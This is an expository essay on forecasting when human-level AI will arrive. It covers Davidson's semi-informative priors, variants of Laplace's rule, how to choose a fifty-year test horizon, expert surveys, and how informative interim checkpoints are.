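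The start date affects the forecast less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4.2% if he counted failures from 1956 and 4.8% if he counted from 2000. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, cuts the chance to 0.2%, but it gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones, which see far more technological progress. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, those before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the chance was about 3%.

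With years as trials, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%, with a range of 1% to 10%. He then averaged this with the estimates from versions that count research and computing, and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The final estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median date after 2100.

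Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Much of that drop comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen.

### Does a "first trial" make sense?

In the simple version of Davidson's model, success is most likely in the first year of research. That is hard to believe, since nobody in 1956 had the necessary computers, data or methods. Davidson agreed that it was unrealistic, and tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls.

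He kept the chance of success within the first century at 25% and changed only how the forecast spread probability over time. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the models moved probability from the earliest years to later ones. So the unrealistic first year seems to distort a forecast made after sixty years of research only slightly.

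An estimate based only on the count of years assumes that forecasters don't know how many problems are left. If they know that several separate problems remain unsolved, the near-term chance of success is much lower. Davidson illustrated this by applying Laplace's rule to each problem separately after 64 years of failure. The chance of finishing by 2036 was 20% with one problem left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. With three left, the chance of finishing by 2120 was still 22%. A forecaster who can name the unsolved problems therefore has much better evidence than the number of years.

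One reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that the trials are not independent, because improving technology makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Davidson replies in his full report that forecasters don't have to take the trials literally. The trials are a way to produce a probability distribution over the total time required, and forecasters can judge that distribution directly and accept it if it looks sensible. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within about 300 years and a one-third chance that it takes more than 600.

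This reply works better for the distant future than for the next few decades. In Davidson's simple model, the yearly chance of success can only fall as failures accumulate, but under the prevailing expectation in the running example, it keeps rising until about year 41. Anyone who thinks AI research builds on itself has a reason to prefer the rising curve, at least for a while, but they cannot learn from the count of failed years whether they are right.

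The length of a trial is also arbitrary, but under Laplace's rule it strongly affects the forecast. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% if each trial lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Davidson avoids the problem by setting the chance over a longer period, such as the first century, and using that to work out the chance for the first trial. A chance of 1/300 for the first year then becomes about 1/3,600 for the first month, and the forecast stays almost the same.

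If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a very high first-trial probability can produce a lower forecast than a moderate one after many failures. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. After 64 failures, that rises to 23% if the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10, since a problem that looked so easy should have been solved long ago. Starting at 1/10 therefore gives a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 7.9% when starting at 1/50. Davidson took this as a reason to distrust first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

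### Waiting as long again

A forecaster can also remove the arbitrary trial length by treating time as continuous. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52%. They use the same evidence and the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from how they divided the time.

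Sevilla and Erdil let the trials become infinitely short. If an event has not happened in T years of waiting, then:

chance that it does not happen in the next t years = 1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

Both seismologists should say 50%. The correction makes little difference after a long wait. For example, after fifty years without human-level AI, the chance that it arrives within the next twenty is 20/70, or 29%, compared with Laplace's 28%.

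The new formula does not correct the early optimism. After one month of AI research, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second month and a 92% chance within a year. Sevilla and Erdil had to add a virtual success to get a usable answer for an event that has never happened, and they warn that this makes very slow rates artificially unlikely. They recommend a method like Davidson's when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

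Under their formula, the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited, so after fifty years it is another fifty. The average wait is infinite, because a small share of the possible waits are enormous. People often connect this result with a logarithmic prior, which gives equal probability to every doubling of the total wait. A total wait of 50 to 100 years is then as likely as one of 100 to 200 years.

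But the logarithmic prior alone does not give a median remaining wait of fifty years. It assigns the same probability to every doubling of the wait, and because the doublings never end, those probabilities cannot add up to 100%, which makes the prior improper. If the forecaster caps the wait at 1,000 years, the median remaining wait after fifty years is 174 years, and with a cap of 10,000 it is 657. To get fifty, the forecaster has to add an assumption that makes long waits less likely. The astrophysicist Richard Gott assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole wait. A random moment has a 1 in 51 chance of falling in the fiftieth year of a 51-year wait, but a much smaller chance if the wait lasts thousands of years, so being in the fiftieth year is evidence that the wait is fairly short.

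In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT, discussed the logarithmic prior in a recorded conversation, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*. Aaronson had guessed that AI smart enough to improve itself was a few thousand years away, an estimate he later criticised in *On being wrong about AI*. He explained that his uncertainty was "in the exponent". Yudkowsky replied that a literal logarithmic prior would put such AI only another fifty or sixty years away, about as long as the field had already existed. He added that if it did take another fifty years, Aaronson would be "estimating 100 years in the future" two days before it happened. Aaronson answered that he had not meant a uniform distribution over all exponents, since no such distribution exists.

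Yudkowsky's remark does not refute the rule, though it makes the rule sound absurd. If 1,000 research projects are unfinished after fifty years and their lengths follow the rule, 500 will have succeeded by year 100 and 750 by year 200. Suppose a forecaster picks any fixed date in that period and gives each unfinished project an even chance of taking at least as long again. Half of them will, so the forecasts are calibrated. The forecaster is badly wrong about every project two days before it succeeds, but nobody could identify that moment without already knowing when the project would succeed.

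A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's later essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. They can know this in advance but can't do anything about it. The AI case looks worse because the expected wait grows, but this growth is justified because the forecaster, unlike the die player, doesn't know the chance of success and is still learning it from the failures.

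The number in Yudkowsky's example also leaves out most of the forecast. After a hundred years of waiting, the rule gives success a probability of about 1 in 18,000 within the next two days, 9% within ten years and 33% within fifty. Someone who planned with these figures would not have ignored AI, even though the median was a century away.

Yudkowsky's example does show that a forecaster who uses only the number of years that have passed cannot warn that human-level AI is close. That is acceptable if there is no other evidence. But if AI systems are visibly improving, or if researchers can say what is missing, a forecaster who still uses only the number of years is ignoring the most useful evidence, and the objection is fair.

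To limit the harm from relying on this kind of rule, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, suggested applying it to the moment when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, after which a more informed forecast can take over. In a comparison quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they described this as predicting when AI would start taxiing to the runway, instead of when it would take off. They used a Pareto distribution, which has the same long tail as the waiting rule, and concluded that this tail should lead people to put more effort into short-term plans. After fifty years of waiting, the rule gives a 17% chance that the wait will end within the next ten years, while a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of fifteen years gives less than half a percent.

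A fifty-year test can still count against the waiting rule. At year fifty, the rule assigns a 50% probability to another fifty years without human-level AI, and the long-delay alternative assigns about 90%. A second fifty years without human-level AI would therefore favour the long-delay alternative over the rule by a factor of 1.8, which is much weaker evidence than the factor of nine against the prevailing expectation.

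### Counting work instead of years

All these calculations treat a year of AI research in the 1960s as equal to a year today, although far more people now do the work. If the amount of research done each year doubles every five years, then after fifty years, three quarters of all the research has taken place in the last ten. The next ten years will add three times as much as the previous fifty combined.

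The forecast then depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts years or research. By Sevilla and Erdil's formula, counting years gives a 17% chance of success in the next decade, because ten more years are a fifth of the fifty already spent. Counting research gives a 75% chance, because the next decade brings three times the past total. If growth stopped at year fifty and research continued at a constant level, the next decade would add 1.4 times the past total, and the chance would still be 58%.

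Davidson considered counting each researcher's year of work as one trial and rejected it. In the example, the chance of success in the next decade would stay at 75% as long as effort kept growing, however many decades had already failed. He thought it unreasonable to be as confident after a thousand years of growing effort as after fifty. This way of counting also puts most of the probability in a narrow range of dates, which does not suit someone who has little idea how hard the problem is.

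He preferred to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far. His justification comes from a standard model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, then:

rate of increase of A = δ × L × A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ measures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Economists infer that φ is below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate. In that case, the level of technology is proportional to the total research done so far, raised to some power. If φ is 0.5, for instance, the power is 2, and 1% more total research raises the level of technology by about 2%. Davidson then assumed that each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI, which implies that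 each 1% increase in total research is also equally likely to produce it.

If research grows at a steady percentage rate, this method produces the same number of trials every year. In the example, the total doubles about every five years in the long run, so there are about fourteen trials a year in both early and late decades. The three-to-one comparison then no longer matters, and the chance for the next decade returns to about 17%. Whether rapid growth in effort should shorten a timeline therefore depends on whether the chance of success is the same for each added unit of research or for each equal percentage increase in the total, which we cannot determine from the record of failure alone.

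Counting trials by percentage growth in research still changed Davidson's forecast, because AI research was growing unusually fast. He estimated that research in general typically grows 4.3% a year, based on the growth of the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based mostly on the growth in published papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as an ordinary year of research. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 160 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as about 40. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

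The extra trials add past failures as well as future chances. For a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the future chances matter more. After fifty failed years, growth at the rate Davidson used would raise this forecaster's chance of success in the next twenty years from about 5% to about 10%. For a forecaster who starts at 1/50, the added failures cancel much of the benefit, and the chance rises only from 12% to 16%.

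The growth can't last forever. At 11% a year, AI researchers would eventually make up most of the world's population. Once their number levels off, each 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, which gives about a 41% chance that AGI takes more than a million years. Few people would defend that figure, but it shows how much a forecast for the distant future depends on what happens to research effort.

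### When the computers were too small

Davidson got his highest estimates when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He started the count at the amount one dollar would have bought in 1956 and ended it at the amount used for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. Over that period, the price of computing fell by a factor of about a hundred billion.

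He also needed to compare the effect of more computing power with the effect of more research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that time. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing power.

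The forecast then depended on future spending. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run by that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. The lower spending figure is already out of date, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

These estimates still count every failure since 1956. Davidson also considered that the early failures may tell us almost nothing. He used a colleague's median estimate that a computer would have to perform about 10^15 operations a second to match the human brain. If developers must run a system of that size for at least two weeks to get it working, then no project using fewer than about 10^21 operations could have produced AGI. GPT-3 used about 300 times that amount, so by 2020 researchers had only just begun to make attempts that could have succeeded.

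Two of his estimates show how much this matters. In one, he counted from 1956 and gave AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run matched all the computation in a human brain over its first thirty years, about 10^24 operations. GPT-3's training run had come close to that level, so its failure to be AGI lowered the forecast substantially, and the chance by 2036 was 12%. In the other, he counted only from 10^21 operations and gave AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run matched all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. This estimate was far more pessimistic about how much computation AGI might need, yet it gave a higher chance by 2036, about 17%, because there were so few failures to count.

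A third version used the same two limits but spread 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty powers of ten between them, so each began with a 4% chance. By 2020 researchers had ruled out 2.7 of them, which raised the chance for the next one to about 4.5%, just as each empty drawer raises the chance for the next in the desk search. This version gave AGI a 15% chance by 2036 with the lower spending figure and 29% with the higher one.

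Davidson combines these results in a summary of how the choice of trial affects the chance of AGI by 2036. "High" here means a high first-trial probability and fast growth in research or computing.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
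| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low estimates hardly change, because someone who thought the problem extremely hard at the start learns little from any kind of failure. The later start matters most to optimists, who would otherwise have to explain why so many attempts failed.

Bayes' rule supports starting the count later. If nobody could have built human-level AI with the computers of 1970 under either the prevailing expectation or the long-delay alternative, then its absence that year had a probability of nearly 100% under both. The likelihood ratio for that year is close to 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence in either view. Only ten or fifteen of the fifty years without human-level AI might help distinguish between them.

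The argument is also easy to abuse. After any disappointing half-century, a forecaster can decide that the serious attempts have only just begun. Davidson suggests giving several start times some weight at the outset and letting the failures change the weights. With a first-trial probability of 1/50 and equal initial weight on starting in 1956 and in 2000, the failures up to 2020 raise the weight on the later start from 50% to 62%, which is not enough to dismiss the earlier decades.

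A lack of computing power would be a much weaker excuse in a fifty-year test that begins now. If the estimate of 10^15 operations a second is roughly right, developers already have enough computing power for a serious attempt, and all of the next fifty years would count. Someone who believes the true requirement is closer to 10^41 operations should say so before the test begins, because on that view even fifty more years might not include a real attempt.

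## How should the horizon be chosen, and why fifty years?

The horizon has to come from the prevailing expectation, and a simple rule is to pick the date by which that expectation gives human-level AI a 90% or 95% chance of having arrived. A count of past failures can't supply a usable horizon. Under the waiting rule, which gives an even chance that a wait will last as long again, reaching a 90% chance of arrival always takes another nine times the time already waited. Seventy years after the Dartmouth workshop, that means another 630 years.

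At the 90% point, non-arrival can favour a much slower rival by up to ten to one, and at the 95% point by up to twenty to one. Even if the prevailing expectation is right, human-level AI has a 10% or 5% chance, respectively, of missing the date. The table shows four possible horizons for the running example, in which the forecaster starts with 80% trust in the prevailing expectation.

| Horizon | Years from the start | Likelihood ratio against the long-delay alternative | Trust after non-arrival | Chance of non-arrival if the prevailing expectation is right |
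|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% point | 25 | 1 to 1.9 | 68% | 50% |
| 80% point | 39 | 1 to 4.6 | 47% | 20% |
| 90% point | 50 | 1 to 9 | 31% | 10% |
| 95% point | 61 | 1 to 18 | 19% | 5% |

Passing the median date without human-level AI is only weak evidence against a forecast, because AI will arrive after a correct median half the time. Forecasters usually publish the median, but a later date gives a better test. Waiting from year 50 to year 61 roughly doubles the strength of the evidence and halves the risk of losing confidence in a correct view. Whether to wait the extra eleven years depends on how people would use the answer. A historian of forecasting can probably wait, but a government may not want to if it has built a programme on the forecast.

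The test can also mislead in the other direction. If the long-delay alternative is right, human-level AI still has a 10% chance of arriving within fifty years. If it did arrive, the forecaster would assign 97% probability to the wrong view. Under this alternative, the chance of arrival is 5% by year 25 and 12% by year 61.

Once the forecaster has set the date, it has to stay fixed. Suppose someone who fully trusts the prevailing expectation recalculates the 90% point after 25 years without human-level AI. Half of the original probability fell within those 25 years, so the new 90% point is the date at which 5% of the original remains, in year 61. Recalculating again at year 50 moves it to year 88, and a forecaster who kept doing this would never reach the horizon. If new evidence justifies a different forecast, it is better to start a second test and leave the first one running.

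### Fifty years in 2013

In 2013, this rule would have given a horizon close to fifty years. The table shows the median year by which each of the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, expected a 90% chance of human-level AI.

| Group | Replies | Asked in | Median year for a 90% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | December 2012 | 2065 | 53 |
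| Most-cited AI scientists | 29 of 100 | May 2013 | 2070 | 57 |
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | November 2012 | 2080 | 68 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | April 2013 | 2093 | 80 |

The two groups with the earliest dates therefore gave roughly a 90% chance of arrival within fifty-odd years. Exactly fifty years would have been slightly too short to reach that point for the most-cited scientists. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, and interpolating between that date and their 90% date of 2070 on a lognormal curve gives about an 80% chance of arrival by 2063.

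These medians also make the respondents look more confident than they were. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers, which 28 of the 170 respondents gave for the 90% question. Counting those answers as later than any date moves the overall median past the published 2075. Individual answers also varied widely. The most-cited scientists' average year for a 90% chance was 2168, almost a century after their median, so a test timed to the group's median would have come too early for many of its members.

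Fifty years was also a standard option on questionnaires. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long human-level computing would take. His graph shows answers of 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. In a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference, 100 of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never" when asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A fifty-year test would have been little use against that expectation, because only the arrival of such machines by 2056 could have counted against it.

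### The same rule in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 disagree so much about the later dates that the rule gives very different horizons. In a Forethought essay, Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast and gives his own. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to dates after about 2050. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He was forecasting AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong.

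By the 90% rule, a test of Kokotajlo's forecast should end in the early 2050s, and a test of Ord's in about 2126. The table compares these forecasts with those of the scientists of 2013 and of the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in spring 2026. The last column again uses a lognormal curve to interpolate between the stated points, except for the panel, whose range comes from its own answers.

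| Forecast | Median | 90% point | Chance of arrival within fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited AI scientists, 2013 | 37 years | 57 years | about 80% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 4 years | about 25 years | about 95% |
| Ord, early 2026 | 12 years | 100 years | about 80% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | just over 30 years | after 2100, if ever | 60% to 80% |

Fifty years is about twice as long as needed to test Kokotajlo's forecast. The extra 25 years would make non-arrival stronger evidence, but people who had relied on the forecast would have to wait another generation for it. Fifty years is too short to test Ord's forecast. His forecast gives non-arrival by 2076 about a 20% chance, so that outcome could favour a slower rival forecast by at most five to one. Waiting until his 95% point would be impractical, since it is about 180 years away on the same curve. Ord deliberately made his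 distribution wide because he thinks the lasting disagreement among experts justifies it.

He was not unusual in this. Ord notes that every leading estimate Epoch AI had gathered by 2023 had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Each one's 90% point was therefore more than fifty years away.

Newer forecasts mostly have earlier medians. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier. But the test depends on the 90% point, and we can't infer from a shift in the median how far that point has moved.

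That point depends heavily on how much a forecaster allows for being wrong in ways nobody has thought of. In August, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) forecast an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. With Brendan Halstead's settings, their model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Even this small adjustment means that 2035 is no longer close to the 90% point.

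The August update also changed the group's forecast to assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. Müller and Bostrom had similarly asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If governments do restrict AI development for twenty years, non-arrival in 2076 would be weak evidence against such a forecast. Whoever sets the test should decide at the start how to treat years of restriction. They could extend the horizon by the length of any slowdown, or ask forecasters for a second distribution that includes the chance of one.

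### Round numbers, careers and lifetimes

People often pick dates for reasons unrelated to where a forecast puts its probability. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because ten feels like the soonest reasonable answer and anything over fifty feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. If so, fifty years may be a popular horizon because it is the longest one people feel comfortable giving. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval at the time ran from 10 to 120 years, so fifty years would have been too short to test his forecast.

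Forecasters are also suspected of choosing dates close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this pattern in 95 published predictions of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint where the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. They concluded that the experts were indistinguishable from everyone else.

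Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the labels were wrong because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had reached a date, such as by a model or by appeal to expert authority. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had made predictions of both kinds and so appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

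The cluster remained after the correction, with 36% of the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong also sorted the predictions again by occupation. The share in that range was 54% among researchers in artificial general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They also can't show why people chose these dates, and some forecasters may simply have believed that AI was twenty years away.

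A horizon of about twenty years is a poor choice because reaching it without human-level AI would change little. In the running example, trust would fall only from 80% to 73%. A forecaster with a median of twenty years and a distribution of the same shape would give a 90% chance of arrival by year 40. Many forecasters would have retired by then, so even an honest twenty-year forecast may go untested during its author's career.

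Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that estimate, so the data did not support the idea.

A forecaster's lifetime does matter in practice, because someone has to be around to score the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala point to research showing that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. A fifty-year test with no earlier checks gives forecasters no such feedback, and most of them will probably never see the result. An institution that expects to last, such as a university or a learned society, could score the forecasts and set earlier dates for checking them.

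### Checking along the way

Brooks's predictions are one of the longest-running examples of nearer checkpoints. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050 (Brooks, 2019). He leaves the original wording alone and, when the result is known, colours the date green if the prediction was accurate, red if it was too pessimistic and blue if it was too optimistic.

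In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He found this ironic because he thought many readers in 2018 had taken him for a pessimist.

The yearly reviews also showed that the meaning of a prediction can change, a problem that a single date in 2050 would have hidden for decades. By 2026 Waymo was running taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but people could still send the cars instructions remotely when they got stuck. Brooks had meant cars that needed no such help. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted one but are not what companies had promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed the definition for his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American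 cities before 2028. He decided to count services with remote helpers, and still expected the prediction to hold.

That post scored seven predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open. Scoring early saves time, but it replaces the actual result with the forecaster's guess about it. An outside scorer would be safer, at least for predictions whose meaning is disputed.

Brooks's format would need two changes before anyone could use it for a fifty-year test. First, it would need probabilities, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without them. Second, it would need more predictions that something will happen "by" a given year. Most of his AI predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and these count as correct for as long as nothing happens. They are a fair test of a sceptic. Brooks said in 2018, for example, that a robot as intelligent, attentive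 and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and an earlier arrival would show he was wrong. Testing the prevailing expectation takes "by" predictions, because non-arrival should count against it. Brooks made a few of these, including one that companies would be flying paying passengers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which failed after both companies in the business paused their flights.

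At the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead compare several measures of progress, such as how much AI speeds up software research, with the values the project's scenario *AI 2027* gave for the same date. In August 2026 they estimated that progress was going at 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, their coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method lets them correct their forecast within months instead of waiting fifty years. But the estimate depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. It also assumes that AI will develop in the way the scenario describes. AI could pass every checkpoint on schedule and then stall at a difficulty the scenario left out.

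A series of checkpoints is also easy to misuse. Suppose someone checks for human-level AI at the dates by which the prevailing expectation gives it a 50%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving, and rejects that expectation the first time AI has not arrived. This rule would reject a correct expectation half the time, because there is an even chance that AI will not arrive by the first date. Each date needs its own stated revision, such as the falls to 68%, 47% and 31% in the running example. Each of these figures already includes the earlier misses, so a forecaster who has reached 31% should not count them again.

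### How much is a checkpoint worth?

Checkpoints are most useful when they track an event other than human-level AI whose probability already differs between the rival views. Suppose the forecaster in the running example names an event that could happen by year 10, such as AI taking over every task in some skilled desk job. The event has a 70% chance under the prevailing expectation and a 20% chance under the long-delay alternative. If it happens, the forecaster's trust in the prevailing expectation rises from 80% to 93%. If it doesn't, that trust falls to 60%.

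There is a standard way to put a single number on this. For a belief held with probability p, the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, is:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define a checkpoint's value of information as the amount by which it should reduce entropy on average. If the event has a probability q, and the belief would move to p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't, then:

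value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

In the example, q is 60%. The forecaster starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which view is right, and the checkpoint reduces this to 0.60 bits on average, a drop of about 17%. Checking for human-level AI itself at year 25 would reduce it by 16%. A well-chosen checkpoint in year 10 can therefore reduce uncertainty as much as waiting 25 years.

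The same calculation gives another reason to put the main horizon near the 90% or 95% point, because most of the available information comes within the first sixty years. A single check for human-level AI at year 39 would remove 38% of the uncertainty, one at year 50 would remove 50%, and one at year 61 would remove 58%. The reduction peaks at 65% around year 94 and then declines, because by then arrival is becoming more likely under the long-delay alternative too.

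If three checkpoint events like the one in year 10 all failed to happen, that would favour the long-delay alternative by 19 to 1, about twice as strongly as fifty years without human-level AI. This holds only if the failures are independent once we know which view is right. A financial crash that cut AI investment could cause all three failures, and then the second and third would add little evidence to the first.

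Real checkpoints have scored much lower than the invented one. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for early events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), each of whom built a "conditional tree", a chain of possible events with an estimate of how much each would change the probability of extinction. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their own forecasts.

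To compare people with different starting beliefs, McCaslin and colleagues divided each question's value of information by the most any question could provide, which is the entropy of the person's starting belief. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet with an ineffective response. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, and the next best removed 3.6%. Popular questions from forecasting websites removed far less. One about machines matching human intelligence removed 0.14%, and a well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 removed 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative as the popular ones.

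The scores come from only eight people, who had to make some of their estimates in under a minute. The scores also concern extinction, and a question that is of little use in forecasting extinction might still be very useful in forecasting timelines. Even so, the study suggests that the dates people most like to watch may not be the ones that should change their minds.

Choosing good checkpoints is also hard for AI systems. Dai and colleagues gave eight language models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each question, the model had to propose a smaller one that would be settled within a particular month and would shift the market's estimate. The researchers measured how far the estimate moved when the answer came out. The three strongest models, which newer ones have since overtaken, did only slightly better than picking a moment at random, and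 the other five were indistinguishable from chance.

A checkpoint either happens or it doesn't, so nobody observes how far beliefs would have moved in the other case. Dai and colleagues could therefore estimate only the average value of many checkpoints, not of any particular one. A fifty-year test would have the same problem, but forecasters can reduce it by writing down beforehand how they would revise their forecasts in each case, as the forecaster in the example did with 93% and 60%.

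## If the date passes, what has been shown?

Whether anyone can say after fifty years that human-level AI has not arrived depends on how it is defined. Forecasts for two definitions that sound almost the same have differed by about seventy years.

### What has to be absent

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In a separate question, they asked about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such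 as serving on a jury.

These questions produced the median dates of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier. Such a wide gap is strange, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap also appeared in earlier rounds. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 researchers expected high-level machine intelligence around 2061 and full automation in 122 years.

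Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the first question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the second, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may not have pictured physical work until they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues say the 2116 date requires economic deployment, but the question asked only whether machines *could* do the work.

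The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation would matter a great deal in a fifty-year test that began in 2023. A lognormal curve through the published 10% and 50% dates for each gives about a 30% chance that high-level machine intelligence will not have arrived by 2073, and a 66% chance that full automation will not have. Someone might start with 80% confidence in the forecast and 20% in a long-delay alternative that gives non-arrival a 90% chance. Their confidence in the forecast would fall to 57% if high-level machine intelligence had not arrived by 2073, but only to 75% if full automation had not.

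A newer survey might narrow the gap, but the 2023 results are the latest published. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, still listed no new round.

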